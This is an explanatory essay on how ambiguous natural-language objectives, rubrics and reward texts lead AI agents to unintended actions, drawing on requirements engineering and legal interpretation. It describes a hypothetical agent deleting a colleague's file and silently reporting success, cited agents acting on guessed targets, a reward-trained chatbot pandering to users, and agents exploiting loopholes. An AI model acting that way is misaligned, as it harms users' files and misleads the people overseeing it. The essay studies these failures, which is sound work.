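# Ambiguity in natural-language objectives as a source of misaligned agent behaviour

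## Background: how a sentence becomes an agent's objective

An objective is the natural-language statement of what a user or developer wants an AI agent to achieve. It is ambiguous when a reader can reasonably interpret it in more than one way, and each interpretation is called a reading. The intended reading is the one the writer had in mind, or would endorse on seeing the alternatives. An agent that acts on a different reading can do damage without malfunctioning in the usual sense, because its actions fit the wording. Lawyers and software engineers have long dealt with this problem, but it is now more common for a sentence to lead to action without a human reading it first.

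A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text in response to text. An agent is a language model with the means to act. Developers usually connect the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and the tools and connecting code (the "scaffolding") let it make and carry out plans with much less human help (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The goal often comes from the user, in natural language. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) singles out three properties that separate agents from earlier AI-powered software: their reasoning core is non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different behaviour; they can call outside tools during a task; and they have some freedom to decide when and how to act. Because of that freedom, an agent that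 misreads a request may already have changed something by the time anyone looks, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's mistaken answer.

A user gives an agent access to a shared folder and writes, "Delete old reports and logs that nobody uses, and tell me when the folder is clean." The folder contains a quarterly report from 2022 that a colleague in accounts opens every month. One sensible reader applies "that nobody uses" to both the reports and the logs, and keeps this report because somebody uses it. Another applies the phrase only to the logs, and deletes the report because it is old. Both readings are correct English, so the wording alone does not settle what happens to the file. Other words in the sentence, such as "old" and "clean", are also ambiguous. Both readers then write back that the folder is clean, and the user cannot tell from the message which reading was followed. Silent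 resolution means picking one reading and acting on it without telling the user that others existed.

### Policies and rewards

When the wording of an instruction does not settle its meaning, the interpretation depends on the reader, and much of how an agent reads comes from its training. Developers first train a language model to imitate text. They then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever earned high rewards more likely. The model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions, is called the policy.

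*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), a paper on how efficiently agentic systems learn, sets out the typical form. A prompt x comes from a collection of tasks D. The policy π, with adjustable parameters θ, produces an output y. When the output is complete, a reward function returns R(x, y), a number between 0 and 1. Training then searches for the parameters that make the average reward as high as possible:

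maximise over θ the expected value of R(x, y), where x comes from D and y from π with parameters θ

For an agent, y can be a whole run, including every file it listed, opened and deleted, and its final message. The developer's intent enters this expression only through R. If R gives a high score to runs that delete files like the accountant's report, the policy learns to delete such files, and nothing else in the expression counteracts this.

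Much therefore depends on where R comes from. For some tasks it is easy to supply, since code either passes its tests or fails them, but no such test decides whether a folder is clean. For tasks like this, developers traditionally used human judgements to train a scalar reward model, a network that returns a single number without reasons. Some developers no longer do so. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes post-training in which scalar reward models are replaced, for tasks that are hard to verify, by data with written criteria and a language model that evaluates the policy's runs.

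A judge is a language model that scores behaviour against a written objective. In DeepSeek's system, the policy and the judge are the same network, and training improves it in both roles together. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, and for many purposes they may be. But a network that misreads a criterion when it acts could well misread it the same way when it scores the result, and then the score would not expose the error.

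### Two routes from text to behaviour

A sentence can therefore steer an agent at two moments. The first is at run time, when the agent reads it as an instruction. The user types the request about the folder, and the finished policy works out what to do. The agent usually also reads text written by developers, namely a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words) and descriptions of the tools. These texts leave a lot out. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on requirements for agents, calls this failure "under-specified agency": the system's authority, its conditions for escalating and its success criteria stay implicit in prompts, tool descriptions and scripts. In the folder case, perhaps nobody wrote down whether the agent may delete a colleague's file.

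On the second route the text does its work earlier. It determines a reward during training, the rewards shape the policy, and the user who later types a request may never see it. The text takes four main forms:

- A direct score, where the judge reads the objective and the record of what the agent did, and returns one number.
- A rubric, which is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that the judge marks as met or not met ("kept every file that someone opened this year").
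- A written principle, which is a general statement that the judge applies across tasks ("avoid harm that nobody can undo").
- Reward code, where a language model turns a description of the wanted behaviour into a program, and the program computes the reward.

Rubrics and principles are closely related. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution, meaning a fixed set of principles, as the criteria a developer chooses before seeing any particular input, and a rubric as the criteria for the input at hand. They also point out that a rubric is a natural-language text and that its ambiguity affects the training that relies on it.

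Outsiders cannot easily tell how much production systems depend on such texts. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers, but note that the documentation is often only partial. The criteria for GLM-5's chat and role-playing data include expressiveness, creativity and coherence, and a judge must decide what each of these means before applying it. Rubrics are attractive because training on them can improve performance. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a study of how rubrics fail as rewards, cites earlier work in which training on rubrics brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over baselines that used a single rating on a scale. A rubric also lets a person see which criterion earned the points, though this helps with ambiguity only if the person and the judge interpret the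 criterion the same way.

The remaining two forms have a longer history in robotics and simulated environments. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) mentions image-and-text models that return a numeric reward from a written prompt, with no hand-built reward function, and two systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward code. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human practitioners on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is good evidence that a language model can turn a clear description into a working reward, but not much evidence about what happens when the description has two readings.

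In a more recent example, from *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), an agent has to deliver all the objects on a map. A hand-set reward covers the delivery itself. It gives 30 points for each object and subtracts 1 for each time step. A language model writes additional reward code for the user's stated preference about behaviour. The delivery reward leaves little to interpret, but the preference is a sentence, and the code will follow whatever reading of it the language model adopts.

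Su and colleagues, who write about teams of agents, similarly distinguish two pathways and warn against conflating them. In one, a language model writes rewards before training and plays no part afterwards. In the other, language models control the agents at run time. They argue that natural-language objectives will replace hand-made reward functions, partly because, they say, language preserves intent. Yet they concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models, or one model under different prompts, might write substantially different rewards from the same words. This seems a large concession, since intent is not preserved if it changes with the model or prompt. They leave open how sensitive the rewards are to wording, as a question for research.

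A misreading also spreads further in training than at run time. At run time, it affects one folder, and the user may be available to answer a question. In training, the judge may apply the same sentence to thousands of runs with no one to consult, and the trained policy then repeats the misreading in the folders of people who had no part in writing the sentence.

### An older discipline with a similar problem

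Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that establishes what a system should do and within what constraints. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists its activities as elicitation (finding out what people need), analysis, specification, validation and change management. These activities produce an agreed specification, which has always been used both to instruct the builder and to assess the finished system. These two uses correspond fairly closely to the two routes above.

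Software requirements are mostly drawn from documents written in ordinary language. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) cites a survey of businesses in need of software, in which 71.8% of the documents available for requirements analysis were in common natural language and only 5.3% were in formalised language. The handbook discusses specifications alongside contracts because both have to tell someone what to do in circumstances the writer must foresee. Both are also harder to interpret when the writer is unavailable. Requirements engineers move on to other projects, and the programmers who inherit the document cannot ask them what they meant. A will is the extreme case, since others carry it out after its author has died.

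The writer's absence matters more because readers often do not notice when they need to ask what was meant. Berry and colleagues describe "unconscious disambiguation", in which a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) had already warned that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it.

In the handbook's example, a control system had to shut off the pumps if the water level remained above 100 metres for more than four seconds. That could mean the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers used the minimum without noticing that there was a choice. In a tank with large, rapid waves, the troughs keep dipping below the limit, so the water can stay dangerously high without the pumps stopping.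 Berry and colleagues admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because they did not know about the waves and all four readings give the same result in still water.

The engineers were competent and still silently resolved the ambiguity, which suggests that a capable reader is not complete protection. They lacked a fact about the tank. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, discuss such gaps in terms of tacit knowledge, which people leave unsaid because they do not realise they have it or struggle to put it into words. Unwritten knowledge is also unlikely to appear in a language model's training data, so Breaux and Singhal expect models to do poorly on tasks that depend on it. Similarly, the agent would not know that the accountant opens the old report every month unless it checked the access records.

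The comparison has limits. A human builder takes weeks and attends meetings, and many misunderstandings come to light along the way. Berry and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that an error costing one unit to fix during specification costs about ten during coding and 200 after deployment, which is the traditional argument for reading requirements carefully at the start. An agent may go from specification to deployment in seconds. Breaux and Singhal expect requirements increasingly to instruct software agents directly rather than guide human implementers. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that AI "transforms ambiguity into executable behavior" and that language models do not negotiate requirements on their own initiative. The latter claim is too strong if it means they cannot. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a system in which one agent asks the user follow-up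 questions, writes a detailed specification and has the user inspect the proposed design before work proceeds, although somebody had to build that step in.

Practitioners seem to discover much of what they want only by watching their agents. Cannavale and colleagues interviewed 36 people who develop agents and found that teams repeatedly scope the need, build the agent, observe its behaviour and revise what they ask for. Over time the requirement turns into criteria for behaviour and evaluation. This is a sensible way to uncover an unintended reading when a failed attempt does little harm, but it is poorly suited to cases like the accountant's report.

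### Sentence, reader or training signal

Suppose the agent deletes the report and the user complains. Part of the cause is the sentence, which permits the deletion. The agent may also have been a poor reader, since a more careful one would have checked who opens the file, or asked. Or training may have rewarded runs that ended with a tidy folder and given no credit for asking a question, so the agent did what it had been trained to do. These causes look identical to the user, but the first calls for a better sentence, the second for a better reader and the third for a different reward. When an agent does something its user did not want, how much is due to the sentence, the reader and the training signal?

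Ambiguity is not always a large cause of misaligned behaviour. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, separates specification, which defines the desired behaviour, from validation, which checks that the definition meets people's needs. Its example of a failure is a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions because training rewarded it for saying things they approve of. That failure comes from the choice of what to reward, so rewording the user's question would not remove it.

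## What counts as ambiguity, and how it differs from vagueness, omission and error

Anyone who blames a deletion on the wording of an objective must first show that the wording was ambiguous, but people use that word for several different faults. Guidance on software specifications from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, counts a specification as unambiguous only if every requirement in it has a single interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that no specification would ever pass this test, because somebody always understands a sentence differently from somebody else. They are more sympathetic to Alan Davis's test, which is to ask ten people what a sentence means. If their answers differ, the sentence is ambiguous. If all ten agree, the sentence is probably clear enough for most purposes, though an eleventh reader may still interpret it differently.

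### Where the second meaning comes from

Berry and colleagues sort ambiguities by their source. Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings, and syntactic ambiguity comes from grammar that allows more than one way of grouping the words. Semantic ambiguity remains after a reader has settled the word meanings and the grouping, and often involves the scope of words such as "all", "a" and "not". Pragmatic ambiguity depends on context, which includes the neighbouring sentences, the situation, and what the writer and reader each know and expect. Berry and colleagues add a fifth category, language error, where a slip in grammar or word choice leaves the reader unsure what the writer meant. They treat vagueness and generality as closely related to ambiguity.

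A reader who is sensitive to language can spot all of these. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, describe four further kinds that only a reader with particular knowledge will notice. That knowledge may be of the rest of the document, the application domain (the part of the world the system serves), the system domain (how software of this sort behaves) or the development domain (how a project divides its work). Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, puts both groups in a single tree. The examples below come from these works, and some are shortened.

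| Kind | Example | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "We finally reached the bank." | A riverbank or a financial bank |
| Syntactic | "The police shot the rioters with guns." | Whether the police or the rioters had the guns |
| Semantic | "All linguists prefer a theory." | One theory for everybody, or one each |
| Pragmatic | "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze." | Whether "they" means the trucks or the roads |
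| Language error | "Every light has their switch." | One switch per light, or one for all the lights |
| Vagueness | "Tall", of a man 1.8 metres in height | Nothing settles whether he is tall |
| Generality | "Sue is visiting her cousin." | The cousin's sex, which the hearer may not need to know |
| Document | "After 2 days", in the specification of a virtual pet | Which earlier event starts the two days |
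| Application domain | "Generate a dial tone." | Which country's standard applies |
| System domain | A rule about what to do if a timer runs out, followed by a sentence on cancelling the timer | Whether the second sentence falls under the "if" |
| Development domain | Lift doors never open unless the lift is stationary | A fact about the hardware, or a task for the programmer |

The last four rows may matter most in practice. Kamsties and colleagues report that one requirements document contained 4 purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on context. They cite psycholinguistic experiments in which readers who consider context usually settle on one preferred reading of an ambiguous sentence. One document is weak evidence for a general ratio, but it is easy to see how context-dependent ambiguities go unnoticed. "Generate a dial tone" has no grammatical ambiguity, and an engineer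 who has worked in only one country would see nothing wrong with it.

The borders between types of ambiguity are open to dispute. In *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues move scope, pronouns and the grouping of "and" and "or" into syntax, arguing that brackets or index numbers would remove the problem if English had them. Their running example is a library system that "shall delete the user and send the notification within a month". A bulleted list can show whether the deadline covers the deletion as well as the notification, but no layout can show whether a notification that never arrived counts as "sent". They keep the term "semantic" for doubts of the second kind. This division seems more useful for somebody repairing an objective, because punctuation can resolve only the first kind.

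### A definition by behaviour

An agent's user cares less about the source of an ambiguity than about whether it changes what the agent does. Write R for the objective, x for a situation in which the agent may have to carry it out, and F_I(x) for the result of following reading I in that situation. Then R is ambiguous for the agent only if

there are two plausible readings I and J, and at least one situation x, for which F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x)

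*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states this condition formally for requirements that a language model turns into code, where F is what the program returns. For an agent, F has to include the state in which the agent leaves the world and the messages it sends. The choice of F affects whether a request counts as ambiguous. Gervasi and colleagues point out that a request whose readings all cost the same to build is ambiguous for the programmer but not for the person estimating the budget. Both readings of the folder request end in the same message, so comparing only the messages would miss the ambiguity that comparing the remaining files would reveal.

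A sentence can be linguistically ambiguous and still fail this condition. In "Rename the file in the archive folder", the last four words can describe the file or specify where the renaming takes place, but the same file gets the same new name either way. Berry's example, "All persons have a unique national insurance number", fails for another reason. On one reading everybody shares a single number, and a database built that way would behave differently, but no sensible reader would accept that reading, and most people do not even notice it.

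Conversely, an instruction can be ambiguous for an agent when a linguist would only call it general. "Sort the reports by date" has one grammatical structure, and "date" has its ordinary meaning. But a report may have a creation date, a last-modified date and a date in its title, and sorting by each could give a different order. The ambiguity arises because the agent has to pick one of these dates before it can sort anything.

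The situations covered by "at least one situation" should be those the agent could meet, including ones the writer never pictured. If x ranged only over tanks without waves, the water-tank requirement would count as clear. An ambiguous request can still be harmless on a given occasion. If nobody has opened any of the old reports for years, both readings of the folder request delete the same files.

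The definition is weak in that it leaves "plausible" to judgement. It also does not say what makes two readings distinct. If every possible cut-off for "old" counts as a separate reading, every vague objective is also ambiguous. The behavioural test is good at discarding ambiguities that make no difference to behaviour, but it cannot distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, omission or error.

### Vague words and missing details

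A vague term has borderline cases. Berry and colleagues observe that no amount of analysis or measurement will settle whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, and that it is also unclear where the borderline cases begin. According to Gervasi and colleagues, the reader of an ambiguous text must choose one meaning from a discrete set of well-defined ones, whereas a vague text has a continuous range of meanings, so an implementation satisfies it to some degree.

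"Old", in the folder request, is both vague and ambiguous. It is vague because a log from last week is not old and one from 2005 surely is, but sensible people would hesitate over some files in between. It is ambiguous because a file's age could be measured from its creation, from the last time anyone opened it, or from the arrival of a newer version. The accountant's report from 2022 is old by the first measure but at most a month old by the second. Asking the user "old since when?" would settle which measure to use and save the report, even if the user meant "that nobody uses" to apply only to the logs, but it would not settle whether fourteen months is long enough. The user has to supply a number for that, and any number will be somewhat arbitrary.

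A strict linguist might not accept that "old" is ambiguous even about the measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates ambiguity from context sensitivity, in which a word such as "I" keeps one meaning and the context supplies part of its content. Perhaps "old" always means "of great age", and the context supplies the starting point. But the agent still has a few possible starting points to choose from, and they lead to different deletions, so the word is ambiguous under the behavioural definition.

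Vagueness can also turn into ambiguity when somebody has to act on it. Gervasi and colleagues describe an interview with a client who wanted a device that sketches the floor plan of an apartment during a viewing. The client asked, "Can I do adjustments later?" The analyst wondered whether "later" meant after the client had left the apartment or as soon as the sketch was ready. By itself, "later" has one loose meaning, but the analyst picked out two times within it because the system's design depended on which one the client meant. The client meant after leaving the apartment.

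Underspecification is a separate problem, in which the objective leaves out something the agent needs to choose between courses of action. The encyclopedia's example is a man with three sisters who says that he will visit one of them. The listener may want to know which, but nothing in the sentence has two meanings. Berry and colleagues borrow a test for such cases from the linguist Cruse. "Cousin" has one general meaning that covers both male and female cousins, and a speaker can use it successfully without either party thinking about the cousin's sex. "Bank" has no general meaning that covers both rivers and money, so the speaker and hearer must choose the same specific meaning.

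The word "delete" is hard to classify. An agent can delete a file by moving it to a bin from which the user can recover it, or by erasing it for good. Although the results differ greatly, Cruse's test suggests that these are not two meanings of the word, because a user can ask for a deletion without having either method in mind. By contrast, the user almost certainly meant "that nobody uses" to cover the reports or meant it not to, and a question would recover what they meant. A question about the bin may instead require them to make a decision for the first time. Sometimes the user cannot supply the missing detail. In another interview that Gervasi and colleagues describe, a biomedical engineer explained that patients measured their blood pressure with "this device". When the analyst asked for its name or brand, the engineer did not know what it was called.

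Context often fills such gaps. In the encyclopedia's example, "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked. A customer would be annoyed to receive it raw in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. An agent that knows where the order was placed does not need to be told whether the meat should be cooked.

### Contradictions and mistakes

An ambiguous objective has more than one reading that an agent could satisfy, whereas an inconsistent objective has none. Suppose the user writes, "Delete everything from before 2024, and keep every file that anyone opened this year." The accountant's report dates from before 2024 and was opened this year, so no reading lets the agent follow both instructions. The agent has to break one or go back to the user.

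In some cases the contradiction appears on only one reading. For example, an agent's standing instructions might forbid it to remove files that colleagues use, and it might then receive the original request about old reports and logs. The request conflicts with these instructions over the accountant's report if "that nobody uses" covers only the logs, but not if it covers both nouns. This context is good but not conclusive evidence for the second reading, because users sometimes ask for things that the standing instructions forbid.

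An objective can also be clear but wrong. If a user means 2014 but types "Delete every report dated before 2024", readers would all understand the instruction in the same way. Asking the user what it means would not reveal the mistake, but showing them the list of reports to be deleted might. Other clear objectives are impossible to carry out. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues had students examine a United States rule on health-record software, one paragraph of which requires controls that let only authorised users see the records. Two students judged this paragraph unambiguous but impossible to implement. Their view is reasonable, because no software can guarantee that an authorised user will not leave a screen unlocked.

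Language errors lie on the boundary between a mistake and an ambiguity. One example is the sentence "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." According to Berry, "only" should stand directly before whatever it limits, so the correct meaning is that the filter marks spam and does not delete it. Most native speakers would take it to mean that the filter marks spam and leaves other mail unmarked. Berry and colleagues observe that two people understand each other if they both know the rule or both ignore it. Misunderstandings arise when only one of them knows the rule, or when a reader cannot tell whether the writer follows it. The common usage may not really be an error, and Massey and colleagues remark on how hard it is to appoint an arbiter of correct English, but the practical difficulty is the same either way.

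### A broader taxonomy for legal texts

Massey and colleagues define ambiguity more broadly than Berry and colleagues do. Their taxonomy has six types: lexical, syntactic, semantic and referential ambiguity, vagueness, and incompleteness. Berry and colleagues would place the referential type under pragmatic ambiguity. The larger difference is that Massey and colleagues count vagueness and incompleteness as types of ambiguity, because vague and incomplete statements also lack a single clear interpretation. This broad definition makes sense for engineers who have to comply with a regulation, since they cannot build from an incomplete sentence any more than from an ambiguous one, and they cannot rewrite the law.

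The number of ambiguities found in a text depends heavily on how broadly ambiguity is defined. Seventeen graduate students spent 50 minutes on 104 lines of the rule and found 33.47 ambiguities each on average. Vagueness accounted for 9.8 of these and incompleteness for 9.0, while lexical, syntactic and semantic ambiguity together made up about 7. More than half of what the students found would therefore not count as ambiguity to a linguist. The students also disagreed about whether a given paragraph was unambiguous, with an agreement score of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training apparently affects which faults readers notice and what they call them. Students who described themselves as technologists reported 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness as those interested in policy or business, who reported 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists.

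Treating vagueness, omission and contradiction as kinds of ambiguity does little harm when engineers only need a list of problems to raise with a lawyer. But the distinctions are worth keeping for an agent's objective, because each problem needs a different repair. An ambiguity requires a choice between readings, a vague word requires a threshold, an omission requires new information, and a contradiction requires a decision about which instruction takes priority.

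### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Almost every sentence with a pronoun is ambiguous by some standard, but most cause no trouble. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, looked for a way to identify the ones that do. They took 200 pronouns from 11 requirements documents and asked at least 13 computing professionals what each one referred to. In one sentence, a prototype "exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse". Every reader took "it" to mean the prototype, although the grammar also allows the process. In another, a schema "models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode". Seven readers took "it" to mean the schema, and six took it to mean the system's behaviour.

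Requirements engineers call an ambiguity nocuous, or harmful, when different readers resolve it differently, and innocuous when they resolve it the same way. On this view, ambiguity depends on the readers as well as the text. A requirement may be harmless among engineers who share a background but become harmful when it reaches a translator who has to write the user manual. The same researchers suggest tolerating more disagreement in rapid prototyping, where people can correct a misunderstanding early, and less where a failure would have serious consequences.

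They also argue that working out the most likely reading does not solve the problem, because some readers still hold the other one. Likewise, an agent might correctly calculate that 60% of users would want "that nobody uses" to cover the reports and still be wrong about the other 40%.

Counting readers leaves out the consequences of a misreading and the writer's intent. The researchers say that they do not estimate how much the choice of reading affects the finished system, so an even split may concern something trivial. An ambiguity is harmful in the full sense only if the different readings also lead to different results. Gervasi and colleagues also criticise similar earlier work for ignoring what the writer intended. Thirteen readers may all agree on a meaning the writer never intended. With an agent, the most important disagreement is between the user and the agent, and agreement among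 other readers cannot rule it out.

### Disagreements that nobody notices

If the writer or the reader notices that a sentence has two readings, one of them may ask about it. Ambiguity is dangerous when each sees only one meaning. In unconscious disambiguation, the reader settles on one meaning without noticing the other. Berry also names subconscious ambiguation, in which the writer doesn't realise the sentence has a second meaning.

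An ambiguity can go unnoticed until the parties act on their agreement, as a famous contract case shows. In the 1860s a buyer and a seller agreed on a cargo of cotton to travel from Bombay to Liverpool on a ship named the *Peerless*. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) recounts that two ships of that name made the voyage that year, one sailing in October and the other in December. The price of cotton fell between the two arrivals, and the buyer refused the cargo from the second ship. The court accepted the buyer's argument that the parties had never agreed on the same transaction, so there was no contract. Lawyers call this a latent ambiguity. Nobody could have found it by studying the wording, because it depended on the fact that two ships shared a name.

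People are also poor at guessing when others read a text differently. Solan and colleagues gave laypeople and judges short stories about insurance claims. In one, the question was whether a person hurt by sandblasting equipment had suffered an injury from "pollution". Both groups disagreed among themselves, and both overestimated how many people shared their view. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the exercise with 1,380 recruits and many more policy terms. In one of their stories, a policy covers damage "from" winds of at least 55 miles per hour, and such a wind drives lake waves into a house. Participants said whether the policy covered the damage and estimated how many people in a hundred would agree. On the controversial stories, they overestimated agreement by about 15 percentage points on average.

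The size of the error varied widely between stories, and where most people did agree, participants' guesses were sometimes slightly too low. The stories also concern borderline uses of words, so they are closer to vagueness and underspecification than to the ambiguity in the example of the rioters with guns. Solan and colleagues think that people easily recognise most other ambiguities once somebody points them out. But if a user and an agent each see only one reading of the folder request, and their readings differ, neither has any reason to point out the ambiguity.

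### When an open term is useful

Gervasi and colleagues argue that ambiguity is not merely a defect, because a writer may deliberately leave a term open, as a form of abstraction, when any of its readings would do. In their library example, a customer who writes "within a month" may not care whether a month has 30 or 31 days. A programmer who understands this can write a single line that adds 30 days to today's date. Otherwise, the programmer may waste effort building an elaborate calendar that handles leap years, which nobody wanted.

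Their argument turns on who has recognised the ambiguity, which gives four combinations:

| | The reader sees several readings | The reader sees one |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer sees several** | Any of the readings is correct | The result is correct, but the reader has given up useful freedom |
| **The writer sees one** | The reader may wrongly assume that every reading is acceptable | The result is correct only by luck, if at all |

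Others have defended leaving requirements open at first. Berry and colleagues cite Goguen, who argued that natural language lets requirements evolve without forcing an early decision on trade-offs that nobody yet understands. They also cite Mullery, who thought that removing every ambiguity would waste effort on requirements that were going to change anyway. Both arguments apply better to asking for a first draft than to asking for something to be deleted.

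Lawyers also leave terms open so that laws can outlast the circumstances in which legislators write them. Massey and colleagues give the example of a law that demands "reasonable" encryption. If it named a particular algorithm, it might be out of date within a few years. The rule on health records requires access for authorised users during an "emergency" but does not define the term. Thirteen of the seventeen students marked this as a deliberate choice. A list of emergencies would probably do no better, because the term is meant to cover the ones nobody foresaw.

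Open terms work in law partly because institutions can settle what they mean. A court can hear evidence about what the parties meant. If doubt remains, the court traditionally interprets the term against the party who drafted the contract, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. No comparable institution interprets a request to an agent, and the agent usually acts before anyone else has considered the wording.

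Gervasi and colleagues' defence also requires the reader to know that the writer left the term open deliberately. Kamsties and colleagues consider this difficult, if not impossible, to tell from the document alone. An agent that takes "old" as a grant of discretion, when the user never thought about the measure, is in the lower left cell of the table. It treats the choice between readings as free, but the user would accept only one. The user can prevent this by making the freedom explicit. "Delete logs older than about two years; the exact cut-off doesn't matter" is still vague, but it makes clear that the vagueness is intended and how far it extends.

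## Ambiguity in words and grammar

A user who writes that the exact cut-off doesn't matter has noticed that the wording leaves something open. People seldom notice that everyday words and ordinary grammar also allow meanings they didn't intend. The grammar of the folder request alone permits four different deletions, even though the request looks like a single instruction.

### Words with several senses

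Linguists divide lexical ambiguity into homonymy, where unrelated words share one form, and polysemy, where one word has several related senses. "Bank" is a homonym, and a sentence about fishing or loans usually makes it clear which word the writer means. Berry and colleagues consider polysemy the larger problem in requirements documents, since separating related senses takes more detailed context. One of their examples comes from a specification for the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet toy. If the user presses two buttons together, "the alarm is turned off". The toy might silence the alarm that is sounding or stop sounding alarms altogether.

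An agent asked to "turn off the alerts from the billing server" could silence them temporarily or disable them permanently. If it disables them, a user who only wanted a quiet afternoon might discover weeks later that the server had been failing without warning. Engineers often guard against lexical ambiguity with a glossary, but Berry and colleagues observe that glossaries usually omit phrases like "turn off" because they seem clear.

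Some pairs of senses recur across many words. In "I like this jacket", "jacket" can mean one garment or every jacket of that design, and "building" can mean an activity or its result. "Cancel the sales report" is ambiguous in the same way as the jacket example, because the agent could cancel the report now in preparation or the whole monthly series.

Some words have both an everyday and a technical sense. In an example from Yang and colleagues, who study code written by language models, a function has to pick out the strings that contain a given "pattern". In everyday English, this could be a piece of text to look for. Programmers also use the word for a regular expression, a template in which some characters have special meanings. If the pattern is "a.c", then under the everyday reading the function should select only strings that contain that exact text. Under the technical reading, it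 should also select strings that contain "abc", because a dot in a regular expression matches any character.

### One name for several things

A name can also refer to several things, as it did with the two ships called *Peerless*. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the best-selling pickup from the maker of the Mustang. The Mustang could be Ford's car or Fender's guitar, and a pickup could be a truck or the part of an electric guitar that senses the strings. A reader who thinks only of the car will not notice that "pickup" is ambiguous too. Park and colleagues report that language models often commit to the car early. In a task with several steps, an agent that settles on one meaning at the start can therefore miss a later ambiguity.

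A description can cause the same trouble as a name. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting a stale branch (a side copy of a project's code). The files, the tools and the correct action were the same in every version. The clearest versions named a unique target, while the least clear used a phrase such as "the old one" that matched several candidates.

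The agents acted only slightly less often when the target was unclear. Across five combinations of model and agent software, they acted in 70.9% of runs with a unique target and in 59.5% of runs where the target was least certain. But when they acted, the share of runs in which they did only what the user intended fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. The share in which they touched a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Unclear wording about the action itself had a smaller effect, reducing the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

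Ji and colleagues count only one action per job as correct, so some agents that chose a "wrong" object may have read the phrase sensibly. The figures are better evidence that guessing leads to unintended actions than that the agents were careless. The agents also never needed permission to act, and a company that requires confirmation would probably catch some of these mistakes.

### Which words belong together

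Even a short phrase can be syntactically ambiguous. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a programming task to compute "the square of A + B". If A is 2 and B is 3, the answer is 25 if "the square of" applies to the whole sum and 7 if it applies only to A.

In an attachment ambiguity, a phrase can modify more than one part of the sentence. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, compare "The man saw the woman with the telescope" with a version in which "dress" replaces "telescope". Both sentences have the same grammar. In the first, either the man or the woman could have the telescope. In the second, readers attach "with the dress" to the woman without hesitation because they know that people don't use dresses to see.

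Language models may use knowledge of the world less reliably than people do when interpreting ambiguous grammar. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested people and models on Turkish sentences in which a clause could describe either of two nouns. The grammar stayed fixed, while the events described made one noun or the other more plausible. People's choices shifted strongly towards the more plausible noun, while the models' choices shifted weakly, inconsistently or in the wrong direction. The study covers one construction in one language, and an agent with time to reason may do better, but the results suggest that a model can have learned a fact about the world and still not apply it when working out which words belong together.

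Combining "and" with "or" creates another kind of grouping problem. In a requirement that Berry and colleagues discuss, an aircraft raises an alert if it is non-friendly and has an unknown mission or could enter restricted airspace within five minutes. Suppose a friendly aircraft is about to enter that airspace. It raises no alert if "non-friendly" applies to both of the conditions that follow, but it does raise one if "non-friendly" applies only to the unknown mission. Mathematicians group "and" before "or", which would produce the alert. English has no such rule, and adopting one helps only if the writer and reader both know it. It is safer to add a worked case, and here a statement that a friendly aircraft must never raise an alert would remove the ambiguity.

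Berry and colleagues also describe a restaurant customer who met the same problem on a menu that offered "a vegetable and salad or soup" with each main course. When he asked the waitress to explain, she repeated the phrase. He then ordered all three, and she told him to choose between the salad and the soup. His order worked better than his question because each reading would have led her to correct it differently. An agent that saw both readings and chose the more convenient one would be exploiting a loophole, which is a different fault from misreading.

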